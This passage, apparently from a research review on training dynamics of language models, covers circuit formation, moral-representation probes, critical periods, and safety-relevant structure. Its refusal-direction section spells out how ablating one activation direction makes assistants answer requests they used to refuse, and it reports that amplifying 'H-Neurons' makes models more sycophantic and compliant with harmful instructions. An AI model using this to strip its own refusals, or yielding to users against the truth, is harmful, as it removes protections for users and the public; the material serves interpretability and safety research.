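The researchers paired each prompt with a corrupted version that called for a different answer, for example one with the names swapped. They estimated how much each connection in the model mattered by approximating the effect of replacing its signal with the one from the corrupted prompt. They then looked for the smallest set of connections that kept at least 80 per cent of the model's performance when all the others carried the corrupted signal.

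Models of different sizes learned each task after a similar number of tokens, and beyond a certain size, extra weights didn't speed up learning. On IOI, the models with 410 million to 2.8 billion weights learned fastest, while the two largest Pythia models, with 6.9 and 12 billion, learned about as slowly as the 160-million-weight model.

The heads behind these abilities also appeared at similar times. Induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens, and the greater-than ability followed immediately. Successor heads, which promote the next item in a series such as "Friday" after "Thursday", emerged at around the same time. Name-mover heads, which copy the correct name in the IOI task, appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens. Copy-suppression heads, which lower the probability of words that have already appeared, emerged in the same period, although their speed and strength varied. All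 of these appeared in the first 3 per cent of training. Since every Pythia model saw the same text in the same order, the similar timing may be due as much to the data as to any general property of language models.

After a circuit forms, the heads that implement it can change even when the algorithm stays the same. In Pythia-160M, one head became a name mover at about 4 billion tokens and abruptly lost that role at 30 billion. The main successor head kept its role until late in training, then lost it just as a head six layers higher became a stronger successor head. Performance on the tasks stayed level throughout.

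To test whether the algorithm had survived these swaps, Tigges and colleagues worked out the IOI circuit of the finished model. Induction heads detect that one name occurs twice. S-inhibition heads use this to direct the name-mover heads towards the other name. The name-movers copy that name, while copy-suppression heads make the repeated one less likely. For each step, the researchers measured how much of the possible effect passed through the heads identified for it, rather than through others that could have influenced the same step. The scores were generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the last step. They stayed fairly steady in every model tested, even when heads changed roles.

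This is good but limited evidence that the algorithm persisted, because a switch to a completely different method would have lowered the scores. The measurements began only once every type of head was present, so they don't cover any methods the model may have used before that. A score of 50 per cent also means that half the effect came through other routes, which could have changed unnoticed. The researchers tracked the algorithm for only one of the four tasks, IOI.

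They tracked the membership of all four circuits using the Jaccard index, smoothed over successive checkpoints. Circuits in larger models kept more of their members, but the gendered-pronoun circuit changed considerably even late in training.

### What happens to heads that leave a circuit

In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) followed individual heads in three models with about a billion active weights each, using up to ten checkpoints per model. For every head, Xu divided its attention to the correct earlier position by its average attention to other positions. A head counted as an induction head if this ratio was at least 50 on sequences of random tokens. Xu also tracked attention sinks, which are heads that attend overwhelmingly to the first token of the text, whatever it is. A head's attention must add up to one, so it has to go somewhere even when no token is useful to that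 head.

| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the whole run | 300 billion | 3 trillion | 5.1 trillion |
| First checkpoint with at least three induction heads | 6 billion | 23 billion | 20 billion (the earliest published) |
| First checkpoint at which half of all heads are sinks | 300 billion | 264 billion | 419 billion |
| Overlap between first and final induction circuits (Jaccard) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.29 |

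Xu traced the final induction heads backwards and found that two-thirds of Pythia's were present after 2 per cent of training, and two-thirds of OLMo's after 0.3 per cent. Xu also screened all the heads at each checkpoint and found early induction heads that later disappeared. In OLMoE, the two strongest induction heads at the first checkpoint had ratios of 165 and 156, which fell to 3 and 1 by the end.

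The overlap figures need care because the final circuits have only three or four heads, so a single change moves the index a lot. In OLMo, no induction head dropped out, and the low overlap came entirely from heads that joined late. Still, the screen found heads that joined late in all three models and strong heads that faded in two.

A head that stops looking like an induction head may still be part of the circuit, so Xu ablated the faded heads and measured accuracy on the random-token test. Pythia's faded heads had become attention sinks. Ablating them lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points when the circuit first formed, but did not lower it at the end. In OLMoE, ablating the faded heads still lowered accuracy by 4 points at the end. Its two strongest faded heads had become duplicate-token heads, which attend from a word to its previous occurrence, and ablating one of them alone lowered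 accuracy by 3 points. A third had become a sink, and ablating it made no measurable difference.

Xu concludes that heads that become sinks leave the circuit, while heads that become duplicate-token heads stay in it with a different function. This is supported by a different OLMoE head that detected duplicates at every checkpoint and was also necessary for the task, although the induction screen never flagged it. Only one model had heads that became duplicate-token heads, so we don't know how common this change is.

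Xu's summary that the ability is stable while its heads change needs qualifying. Accuracy on the random-token test was only about 4 to 5 per cent at the final checkpoints. It must have been at least 10 per cent when the circuits formed, because removing the heads at that point lowered it by that much. Performance on this artificial test therefore fell by half or more. The models may have stayed just as good at continuing repetitions in natural text, which Xu did not measure over training. But the decline fits a warning from Singh and colleagues, who cite earlier work in which in-context learning emerged and then disappeared with enough further training.

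In OLMo and OLMoE, attention sinks became widespread only after 10 to 20 times as many tokens as the first induction circuit had needed. In OLMo the share of heads acting as sinks jumped from 7 to 70 per cent between two sampled checkpoints, at 117 and 264 billion tokens. In the other two models the share rose gradually. No model had a sink in its first two layers at any point, and the earliest sinks appeared in the middle layers.

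In all three models, Xu found that every head that became a sink stayed one, even as the number of sinks grew to dozens or hundreds. Sinks therefore have the most settled location of any structure in this study, although they do not form early. A head that has become a sink has also largely stopped processing the content of the text.

### Less reuse, then a late jump in accuracy

So far a circuit has meant whatever the model uses for a task on average. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, asked whether the model uses the same components for each example of a task. They split models into attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, and took the most important 10 per cent of these components for each example as that example's circuit. Their measure of reuse is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the common core:

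Reuse = average over examples of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|,

where Cᵢ is the circuit for example *i*, and S contains the components that appear in at least 95 per cent of the examples' circuits. OLMo 2 1B has 272 components, so each circuit has 27. If 15 of them belong to the core, reuse for that example is 56 per cent.

They applied this to ten checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, eight from the main stage of pretraining and two from midtraining. Reuse was highest within the first 32 billion tokens, at 44 to 67 per cent depending on the task. Most of the decline came between 76 and 399 billion tokens. For the rest of the main stage, reuse was 19 to 26 per cent on IOI and below 20 per cent on the other tasks. Reuse eventually fell to zero on a test of Boolean logic, because no component appeared in at least 95 per cent of the circuits.

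For most of the main stage, the model couldn't do most of these tasks, and its accuracy on addition, science questions and a test of matching colours to answer letters was close to chance. High reuse at that point may only mean that a barely trained model processes every prompt in much the same way, rather than that a circuit formed early and later dissolved. In finished models from other families, Li and Subramani found that circuits of this kind were hardly specific to their tasks. Ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than ablating another task's circuit.

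The circuit found for a task also depends on the method used to estimate importance. Li and Subramani compared two methods, including the one Tigges and colleagues used in the Pythia study. For the same task, the two methods gave circuits with a Jaccard overlap of only 0.23, while the Pythia study's method gave circuits for two different tasks that overlapped by 0.56. Counts of how many members a circuit keeps may therefore partly reflect general-purpose components that appear in every circuit. The evidence for the IOI algorithm is stronger because Tigges and colleagues also tested what its heads do.

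The clearest changes came during midtraining, which used about 50 billion tokens of selected data. Accuracy rose from 2 to 37 per cent on addition, from 27 to 60 per cent on the easier science questions, and from 38 to 98 per cent on the colour test. Reuse also rose on the colour test, to between 30 and 33 per cent, but fell to 7 per cent on IOI.

For IOI, the researchers also compared ablating a larger circuit, with 30 per cent of the components, against ablating a random set of the same size. From 9 billion tokens to the end of the main stage, ablating the circuit removed a larger share of the model's accuracy than ablating the random set, by 50 to 70 percentage points. After midtraining, the difference was only 9 to 13 points. Either the model had come to rely less on that circuit, or it had become more sensitive to losing any components.

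These changes happened while the learning rate was falling, which by itself should have slowed them. A structure that stayed stable through trillions of tokens of general text can still change within about 50 billion tokens of different text.

### A German neuron that becomes necessary later

The heads in Pythia changed while the algorithm stayed the same, but existing parts can also persist and acquire new connections. *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues, 2023) studied a neuron in Pythia-70M that is active on German text, and the model's ability to complete common German three-token sequences. In the finished model, neurons in later layers recognise these sequences, but they depend on the German neuron being active.

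The neuron and the ability both appeared at around the tenth of Pythia's 154 checkpoints, while the learning rate was still rising. Until about checkpoint 30, switching off the German neuron barely affected the loss on the three-token sequences. The effect then grew gradually, until switching the neuron off more than doubled that loss. On German text generally, the increase in loss grew from 0.4 per cent at checkpoint 20 to over 10 per cent at checkpoint 100. The researchers call the result a second-order circuit because it joins two circuits that had already formed separately.

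After the two parts joined, the model predicted the sequences only slightly better than before. Quirke and colleagues suggest that the link stops the sequence-detecting neurons from firing on text in other languages, but did not establish this. They also chose sequences for which the German neuron mattered in the finished model, so the gradual rewiring may not be typical of German text in general.

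This ability had settled early by ordinary measures of function and location, because the model completed the sequences well and the key neuron was in place. But an ablation at checkpoint 20 would have given the wrong idea of what the neuron was for. Early detectors are also a poor guide to which neurons will matter. At some point in training, 229 neurons could tell German from English with good accuracy, but most lost this ability within a few checkpoints, and few ever had much effect on the model's predictions.

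### Moving a circuit by damping one component early

All the evidence on real pretraining runs so far comes from saved checkpoints, which show where a circuit ended up but not whether it could have formed elsewhere. Cheng and colleagues tested this by training hybrid models, in which only every fourth layer has full attention. The layers in between mix in information from nearby tokens or from a running summary of the text. Their model had eight layers and 79 million weights, with full attention in the fourth and eighth layers, so an induction circuit could form in either half. Earlier layers in that half would carry "Anna" to "Oslo", where the full-attention layer could attend to it.

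Without intervention, the circuit formed mainly in the first half in all three training runs, which used different seeds. In a further run, the researchers damped the weights that the early layers use to mix in the preceding token, but only for the first 3,000 of 30,000 steps, and compared the result with an otherwise matched run. To measure how much each half carried, they disrupted the information there and recorded how much the correct answer's lead over a wrong one fell in logits, the model's raw scores before it turns them into probabilities.

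| | Matched run | Early damping |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying in the first half | 3.27 | 0.19 |
| Matching in the fourth layer | 5.41 | 0.02 |
| Carrying in the second half | 0.04 | 6.89 |
| Matching in the eighth layer | 2.72 | 9.56 |

The circuit had moved to the second half of the network, and it stayed there after the damping ended, even though it could have moved back to the early layers during the remaining nine-tenths of the run. The new location did not obviously harm the model, which predicted reused names in code better than the model from the matched run but was slightly worse at one kind of distant recall.

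This result comes from a single run, and a smaller experiment found a weaker effect. In four-layer models trained on artificial tasks with five seeds, damping reduced the first stage's carrying only from 9.79 to 7.08, while the second stage's rose from zero to 0.54. Recall accuracy fell from 98 to 91 per cent. The circuit mostly stayed where it was but worked less well.

If the larger result holds up, the damped run shows that the architecture doesn't require the circuit to form in the first half of the network, even if it forms there in every ordinary run. It would also show that a brief early disturbance can have a lasting effect on the circuit's location, as one would expect if the order of learning matters. Checkpoints could not have shown either. The likely reason for the lasting effect is that once one part of the network has solved a problem, little error is left to train another part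 to solve it. But nobody tried to move the circuit back, so the experiment doesn't show that later training couldn't have done so.

The result is discouraging for a developer who hopes to prevent an ability by suppressing a component early, because the ability formed anyway in a different place. An ability can also arise through a different algorithm. When Cheng and colleagues strengthened the running summary in another set of small models, recall accuracy was 98 per cent with no measurable carrying to the earlier position. The models had learned to read the answer directly from the summary, without the induction circuit. They would have been hard to tell apart from models that use the circuit by accuracy alone.

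### How far the second premise holds

The argument for early intervention depends on structures that stop changing once they have formed. Of the four senses of "settled", circuits come closest to settling in function, at least on simple tasks and while the training data stay the same. The IOI algorithm in Pythia is the best example. Only the attention sinks fully settle in location, and they form late. None of these studies tracked a circuit's geometry or weights closely enough to show whether either had settled. A developer who finds that a model solves a problem with a particular algorithm at an early checkpoint has reason to expect the same algorithm later, but a list of the heads that carry it out will go out of date.

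The circuits in these studies are also a biased sample. Researchers comparing models of many sizes choose tasks that even the smallest can do, and models learn such tasks early. Tigges and colleagues warn that results may differ for harder tasks, which more algorithms could solve. OLMo 2 1B's accuracy on addition and the science questions stayed near chance until midtraining, so whatever circuits the finished model uses to answer them correctly had little time to settle before pretraining ended.

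## How early models represent morality, harm and refusal

The circuits whose formation has been dated best are those that copy names, compare years or continue repeated text. But the first premise of the argument for early intervention concerns safety-relevant abilities, such as recognising a harmful request and refusing it. A model fresh from pretraining may represent a request for a poison recipe as harmful and still supply the recipe, because pretraining mostly teaches it to continue text. For the model to refuse, that representation must also change what it writes.

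### Moral words and moral meaning

*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* examines the start of training most closely. In it, Orion Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on the 37 early checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 to tell apart two versions of a sentence that differed in only a word or two. At each checkpoint, Reblitz-Richardson averaged the activations over the sentence, trained one probe for each of the model's 16 layers, and took the mean of the probes' accuracies.

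| What differs within a pair | Example | Accuracy from vocabulary alone | First step with 70% probe accuracy | Probe accuracy at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One morally loaded word | "betrayed" or "greeted" the woman | 86% | 1,000 | 96% |
| One positive or negative adjective | "excellent" or "terrible" food | 80% | 2,000 | 98% |
| Moral meaning that depends on several words | lying to "protect" or "humiliate" a brother | 63% | 5,000 | 77% |
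| Grammar | "the finished report" or "finished the report" | 59% | 6,000 | 77% |

Probes could distinguish morally loaded words by step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. This result alone is weak evidence about how the model represents morality, because a probe can succeed by detecting vocabulary. To show how well vocabulary alone can do, the third column gives the accuracy of a bag-of-words classifier, which uses only the words a sentence contains. On the first set of pairs, this classifier scored 86 per cent without any language model, while the model's probes averaged 76 per cent at step 1,000. The order in which the four probes succeeded also matches the order of the bag-of-words scores exactly, so it may only reflect how well vocabulary predicts the answers in each test.

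Reblitz-Richardson wrote the third set of pairs to avoid this problem. The contrasting words are fairly mild on their own, and their moral significance depends on the rest of the sentence. Giving a stranger the last loaf of bread is generous if the stranger is hungry but rather pointless if the stranger is wealthy. A probe could still memorise that "hungry" goes with the moral version, so the important test is whether the probe transfers to sentences of a different kind.

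The pairs follow four constructions, in which the moral difference lies in the motive for an act, who receives it, its consequence, or the roles of the people involved. The study trained a probe on three constructions and tested it on the fourth, which shares almost no contrasting words with them. In the finished model, the probe scored 85 per cent on the unseen construction, compared with 60 per cent for a bag-of-words classifier given the same task.

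Across the early checkpoints, transfer accuracy rose from 55 per cent, which is near chance, to 67 per cent at step 2,000, 78 per cent at step 5,000 and about 82 per cent at step 9,000. It then stayed at that level up to step 36,000. Between roughly 4 and 19 billion tokens, the model therefore learned to combine words into something like a moral meaning. This estimate is better than the one from the table because it doesn't depend on comparing tests with different vocabularies.

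A bag-of-words classifier is a rather weak baseline because it treats all words as unrelated. The model's embeddings may place "humiliate" close to "hurt", so a probe could transfer just by detecting unpleasant words. The pairs about recipients count against this explanation, because their moral version often has the less pleasant word ("hungry" instead of "wealthy"), and transfer was at least 80 per cent on every construction. However, there are only 200 of these pairs, all in English, and the study did not test them on early checkpoints of a larger model. The plateau at 77 per cent could be a limit of the small model or of the probe, which averages over the whole sentence and so discards word order.

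### How much noise the representation tolerates

Accuracy on the morally loaded words reached 94 per cent by step 4,000 and hardly moved afterwards. A probe that is nearly always right can't register further improvement, so Reblitz-Richardson proposed a second measure, fragility. The idea is to add random noise to the activations and increase it until the probe fails. The critical noise of a layer is

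σ* = the smallest σ at which accuracy falls below 60 per cent,

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and guessing would give 50 per cent. Two probes may both score 95 per cent, but if one separates the sentences by a wide margin and the other only narrowly, noise will upset the second much sooner. A representation that repeats the same information in many directions will also tolerate more noise.

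Accuracy stayed level between steps 4,000 and 36,000, but at first sight the moral distinction seemed to become four times easier to disrupt, as average critical noise fell from 18.3 to 4.7. By step 36,000, late layers also tolerated about seven times as much noise as early ones.

Most of this pattern came from differences in activation size. A typical activation in this model has a size of about 0.13 in the early layers and about 1.0 in the late ones. Noise of size 0.3 is more than twice the signal in an early layer but less than a third of it in a late one, so the early layers would look fragile however good their representations were. When Reblitz-Richardson rescaled each layer's activations to the same size at every checkpoint, the fall from 18.3 to 4.7 became a slight rise from 13.8 to 15.0. The gap between late and early layers shrank to a factor of about two, and this remaining gap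 may come from other differences in how the activations vary.

For the pairs whose moral meaning depends on several words, uncorrected critical noise fell from 6.6 to 1.8, while corrected critical noise rose from 4.1 to 5.9. The study calls both corrected curves flat. On this evidence, the moral representation changed little after accuracy levelled off, which supports early settling more than the uncorrected figures did.

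The study recommends the uncorrected measure for comparisons within one layer, on the assumption that the scale is fixed there. That assumption doesn't seem to hold between checkpoints. The uncorrected decline appeared in early, middle and late layers, and rescaling removed it from the average, so activations must also have shrunk within layers during training.

Fragility was more informative than probe accuracy in a small fine-tuning experiment. Starting from the checkpoint at step 1,000, Reblitz-Richardson trained three versions of the model for another 1,000 steps each. One was trained on fables and fairy tales, another on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and the third on Darwin, as a control without moral teaching. Moral probes scored 74 or 75 per cent on all three, so explicitly moral text made moral content no easier to detect than Darwin did. The version trained on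 repeated statements was the most fragile, with a corrected critical noise of 1.37, against 1.75 and 1.87 for the other two. The difference between the statements and the fables was only just statistically significant, and there was one training run per text. If this difference holds up, early training text can affect how robustly a model represents a moral distinction without affecting whether a probe can detect it.

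### Six moral directions

In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained six probes, because a single probe for "moral or neutral" can't show whether a model distinguishes cruelty from, say, disloyalty. Each probe covers one category in Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that divides moral concerns into care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Each trained probe defines a direction in the activations along which moral sentences in its category differ most clearly from matched neutral ones.

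To see how the model relates these concerns, the study measures the angles between the six directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two directions that coincide and 0 for two at right angles. Every pair would score 1 if the model had only a general signal for moral content, and 0 if it had six unrelated signals. In the finished OLMo 2 1B the average was about 0.26, so the directions are largely distinct but overlap somewhat. The average was 0.013 for six non-moral contrasts built in the same way, such as past and present tense.

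| Training step | Average similarity of the six directions | Average probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 51% |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 73% |
| 2,000 | 0.31 | 87% |
| 5,000 | 0.34 | 97% |
| 36,000 | 0.29 | 96–98% |

The average similarity settled at around 0.3 by step 2,000, while the probes were still improving. It declined slowly after step 5,000, so the six concerns became slightly more distinct even though probe accuracy had stopped rising. Reblitz-Richardson describes the layout as gradually refined, not frozen. The finished model's average of 0.26 suggests that the decline continued well beyond the early checkpoints.

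As with the other structures, this is evidence about geometry, and it is fairly coarse. The average over the 15 pairs of directions can stay level while individual angles change, or while all six directions rotate together. The measurements therefore don't show that the direction for care at step 2,000 is still the direction for care at the end of training. A developer would need to know this before building a monitor on an early checkpoint.

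The directions are also hard to estimate, because each comes from 32 pairs of training sentences in a space of 2,048 dimensions. When Reblitz-Richardson resampled the sentences, the directions were reliable in the upper ten layers, with one borderline exception, and less reliable in the lower six, so the table covers only the upper ten. An earlier version of the analysis, which did not fix the random seed, showed spikes at every 5,000th step that disappeared in the rerun. Finished models with 7 billion weights and with a mixture-of-experts design have similar geometry, but they come from the same laboratory and were trained on comparable data. The six directions may share a general response to emotionally charged text. The non-moral comparison included ordinary positive and negative sentiment, but not a matched set of emotional contrasts that would settle the question.

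### Moral structure before and after post-training

The early checkpoints all come from one small model. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) covers seven models, but only at the end of pretraining and after post-training. It compares each base model with its assistant version. The models come from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families and have 7 to 70 billion weights.

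For five moral foundations (the same list without liberty), the researchers averaged a model's activations on about 200 short scenarios and subtracted the average for contrasting scenarios to get a direction for each foundation. Some of the contrasting scenarios broke conventions without being immoral, which helps to separate immorality from oddness. The researchers then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern. The fairness direction, for example, worked if posts about fairness scored higher along it than other posts did.

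In all seven base models, all five directions separated posts with the matching label from posts without it, though often only modestly. The two groups' scores were 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations apart. In the weakest cases, a randomly chosen post with the label would outscore one without it only about 55 per cent of the time. Real posts are a harder test than matched sentence pairs because they vary in many ways besides their moral content.

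Post-training changed this structure differently across model families. The separation for care grew by 0.35 in Llama-3.1-8B, and the separation for sanctity grew by 0.25 in Mistral-7B. In Qwen2.5-7B, the separation shrank for all five foundations, by between 0.09 and 0.34. Llama-3.1-70B changed comparatively little. Both Llama models also became more consistent across layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, moral posts scored on the wrong side of the conventional ones in 33 per cent of layers before post-training and 4 per cent after.

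Yu and colleagues conclude that post-training rewires moral structure but does not create it. The base models are good evidence that post-training does not create it. But they can't show whether the structure formed early, because they have already finished pretraining, and some developers, including Olmo 3's, add instruction data towards the end of pretraining. Structure that is present in the base model can also still change in later training. A change of 0.35 is large when the strongest separation in any base model is 0.71.

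### The refusal direction

Refusal has a different history. In many assistants, researchers can suppress refusals by removing a single direction from the activations. They find it by subtracting one average from another:

r = (average activation on harmful requests) − (average activation on harmless requests),

both taken at the position where the model is about to write its first word. To ablate the direction, they remove from each activation vector h whatever part of it lies along r:

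h′ = h − (h · r̂) r̂,

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. If refusal depends on this direction, the model will now answer requests that it used to refuse.

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, applied this test to five released versions of OLMo 2 1B, using 60 harmful requests. The base model refused few of them, and ablating its direction made a negligible difference. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused nearly all of them, and ablation reduced refusals. The reduction was considerably larger after preference optimisation and in the two later versions. The directions estimated from supervised fine-tuning onwards were all closely aligned with the final one, so the direction was already in place after the first stage of post-training.

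The base model's result calls for caution because the model rarely refuses, which leaves ablation almost nothing to remove. A more informative test would be to add the assistant's refusal direction to the base model's activations and check whether it starts to refuse. Labunets also notes that the base model could have some other refusal mechanism that this method misses. Failure to generalise to new requests can't explain the negative result, since Labunets estimated each direction from the same requests used to test it, which favours the ablation. The comparison shows when a working refusal direction appears but not which part of post-training produced it, because the released versions differ in data, objective and length of training.

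The subtraction gives a direction in any model, even one that never refuses, because harmful and harmless requests differ in topic and wording. The direction found in a base model is therefore not necessarily a refusal direction. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) compared the base model's direction with the directions produced by three post-training methods in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. Each method moved the direction away from the base model's and from those of the other two methods. The directions from ordinary supervised fine-tuning and ORPO, a preference method, were closer to each other than to the direction from the third method, Ra-SFT. That the direction depended so much on the post-training method suggests that refusal does not simply use a direction fixed during pretraining.

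### Neurons linked to hallucination

The strongest evidence that a behavioural tendency can start in pretraining concerns hallucination, in which a model gives a plausible but false answer. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons that predict hallucination in six models with 4 to 70 billion weights. They asked each model each trivia question ten times, then kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always got wrong without admitting ignorance. This removed answers that were right or wrong by luck.

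The researchers measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output while the model wrote the answer itself, excluding filler such as "The answer is". They then trained a classifier to predict false answers from these contributions, with a penalty that pushed the classifier's weights for most neurons to zero. The neurons that still counted towards a prediction of hallucination are the H-Neurons, which made up between 1 and 35 of every 100,000 neurons.

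In Mistral-7B, a classifier using these neurons identified false answers to trivia questions with 78 per cent accuracy, compared with 62 per cent for one using the same number of random neurons. The advantage mostly held for biomedical questions and for questions about things that don't exist. The one clear failure was in Llama-3.1-8B, where accuracy on questions about non-existent things was 43 per cent, below chance.

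These neurons matter for safety because they affect more than answers to trivia questions. Gao and colleagues multiplied their activations by factors from 0 to 3. With larger factors, the models generally became more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading context, abandon correct answers when a user objected, and comply with harmful instructions. They interpret this as a general tendency to comply at the expense of truth or safety. The trend was not smooth in every model, and strong amplification may push a network into states it never normally enters.

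To find out where the neurons came from, Gao and colleagues took the classifiers they had trained on the assistants and applied them unchanged to the corresponding base models. Post-training changes the size of activations, so a fixed threshold for "hallucinating" would have been unfair. They instead measured how often a classifier gave a false answer a higher hallucination score than a correct one. This happened clearly more often than chance in all six models and on all three sets of questions, and more than 86 per cent of the time on the trivia questions in the two Mistral models.

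They also measured how much instruction tuning changed each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, and ranked all neurons from 0 (most changed) to 1 (least changed), so the average across all neurons was 0.5. The H-Neurons in Mistral-Small had an average rank of about 0.97, which means tuning changed them much less than most other neurons. In the Gemma and Llama models, the H-Neurons' average rank was above 0.58, a much weaker but still statistically significant tendency.

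The neurons were therefore already linked to false answers before post-training, which changed their weights comparatively little. Their influence on compliance may be newer. The tests on base models covered only prediction, and nobody amplified the neurons to see whether a base model became more compliant. A neuron with unchanged weights can also have a different effect if earlier layers send it different inputs or later layers use its output differently. The base-model results were compared with chance. Random neurons had already beaten chance in the assistants, so part of the base-model result may come from information spread widely through the network. Gao and colleagues compared only base models and assistants, so the neurons could have formed at any time during pretraining.

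### Representing harm and acting on it

OLMo 2 1B represented context-dependent moral meaning after about 19 billion tokens, but a working refusal direction appeared only with supervised fine-tuning. The first premise therefore holds for moral representation but, at least in this model, not for refusal. Sycophancy shows a similar split. Models can already give in to users often before pretraining ends, but they learn which questions to give in on mostly during post-training.

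Moral representations can influence a model's answers even before post-training. Yu and colleagues added the direction for each moral foundation to a model's activations while it filled in a questionnaire about moral values. The answers shifted roughly in proportion to the amount added in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, across base models and assistants. After post-training, the shift per unit added rose from 0.41 to 1.42 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.13 to 2.62 in Mistral-7B, but fell to between a quarter and a half of its earlier value in the Qwen models. Post-training can therefore change how strongly answers respond to a representation formed in pretraining, though the experiment doesn't show how much a model relies on that representation when nothing is added to its activations.

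Probes might also lead a developer to edit the wrong layer when trying to change a model's behaviour. In an exploratory test on Olmo 3 7B, *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* found that moral content was easiest to read in the middle layers, but at the final checkpoint, intervening in the first layer had the most effect on the model's output. The test had no controls to show that this effect was specific to morality, and a disturbance in the first layer affects every layer after it.

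A more important limitation for safety is that early moral representations are weak evidence that a model recognises dangerous requests equally early. The probes use sentences that describe wrongdoing, such as betraying someone or lying to humiliate a brother, but a harmful request may not describe any. Someone who asks how to culture a dangerous bacterium can use the same words as a microbiology student. To recognise the danger, a model needs to know what the bacterium does and what the person might do with it, and a small model may know neither after 19 billion tokens of training.

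## Whether networks lose the ability to change

Moral representations start to form early, but this matters for the timing of safety work only if later training has trouble changing them. A structure that has stopped changing in one training run may still change under different training. Whether it is hard or impossible to change depends on the network's plasticity, its capacity to learn new things under further training. Checkpoints from an undisturbed run can't show this, so researchers have to give the network new data and measure how quickly it learns and how well it ends up performing.

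Showing that a structure cannot change is much harder than showing that it is difficult to change, because a structure that survives one training recipe may not survive another. Elasticity is the proposed tendency of a fine-tuned model to return towards its pretraining distribution when trained further. Even if models have this tendency, it doesn't show that they cannot change, since fine-tuning must have already changed them.

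### Critical periods in image classifiers

The best-known evidence that early training can do lasting damage comes from image classifiers. In biology, a critical period is a stretch of early life in which a temporary sensory problem causes permanent harm. For example, a kitten that has one eye covered during this period permanently loses vision in that eye.

Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, tested whether artificial networks have such periods too. They trained networks to classify small pictures of objects, 32 by 32 pixels. For the first part of training, they blurred the pictures by shrinking them to 8 by 8 pixels and enlarging them again. They then trained every network on sharp pictures for another 160 epochs, or passes through the training set, so that all the networks had the same amount of training on sharp pictures after the blurring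 ended.

Networks recovered if the blur ended early. If it lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, their error rate was up to three times that of a network trained only on sharp pictures. The researchers also blurred the pictures for just 40 epochs, starting at different times. Sensitivity to blur peaked around epoch 30, while the network was still improving quickly, and late blurring did little or no harm.

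The damage also depended on the kind of disturbance. Turning the pictures upside down or shuffling the labels caused no lasting damage, and replacing every picture with random noise did less harm than blurring. Achille and colleagues suggest that blurring is worse because the network wrongly learns that pictures have no fine detail, whereas it learns nothing about pictures from noise.

They also estimated how strongly the network's predictions depended on its weights. Their measure, based on Fisher information, is the average squared size of the gradient of the log-probability:

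tr(F) = E ‖∇ log p(y | x)‖²,

where x is a picture and y is a label drawn from the network's own predictions. This quantity rose quickly at the start of training and fell once accuracy began to level off, and sensitivity to blurring followed a similar curve. In networks trained on blurred pictures, the strongest connections were in the top layer instead of the middle ones. If sharp pictures arrived early, the middle layers regained their importance. If they arrived late, the balance between layers hardly changed.

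Achille and colleagues concluded that no amount of further training could overcome the damage. *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (Pawlak, 2025) reproduced the effect, but also tested resetting the learning rate when the good pictures arrived. In the main setup, the learning rate fell by 3 per cent per epoch, so after 100 epochs of poor pictures it was only about 5 per cent of its initial value. Resetting it almost closed the gap. In a related experiment, in which the network first trained on only 1,000 pictures, the reset closed the gap completely.

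A falling learning rate can't be the whole cause, because Achille and colleagues also found critical periods at a constant rate. But if a higher rate can undo most of the damage, the early structure could still be changed, though this was hard under the original recipe. Pawlak also found that when only some categories had poor pictures, the resulting confusions were harder to notice and responded less well to changes in the learning rate.

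### Why an early lead can last

In *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023) looked for the simplest network that has a critical period. A deep linear network just multiplies its input by one matrix after another. Theirs has two pathways, A and B, which process the same input and add their results, a little like two eyes. With three layers in each pathway, the output is

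y = (A₃A₂A₁ + B₃B₂B₁) x.

Under some simplifying assumptions about the data and the starting weights, the task splits into independent features that the network learns separately. Each feature has a strength *s*, and the competition between the pathways follows from how they learn it:

1. The pathways contribute amounts *a* and *b* to the feature. The network has learned it when *a* + *b* = *s*.
2. A pathway's contribution is the product of its layers. If all D layers of pathway A start with the same strength *q*, then *a* = *q*ᴰ.
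3. Training changes each layer in proportion to the product of the other layers and to the remaining error: d*q*/d*t* = *q*ᴰ⁻¹ (*s* − *a* − *b*).
4. The whole pathway's contribution therefore grows at the rate d*a*/d*t* = D · *a*^(2 − 2/D) · (*s* − *a* − *b*). The equation for *b* is the same with *a* and *b* swapped.

The last equation shows why depth matters. While some error remains, the ratio of the two growth rates is (*a*/*b*)^(2 − 2/D). With one layer, the exponent is zero, so both pathways grow equally fast regardless of which is stronger. With two layers, a pathway that is ten times as strong grows ten times as fast and keeps its tenfold lead. With four layers, it grows about 32 times as fast, so its lead widens.

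Suppose pathway B can't learn for a while at the start. Pathway A grows alone until it accounts for the whole feature. By the time B can learn again, the error, *s* − *a* − *b*, is close to zero, so B barely grows. If the interruption comes after both pathways have learned the feature, the error is already close to zero, so the interruption makes no difference.

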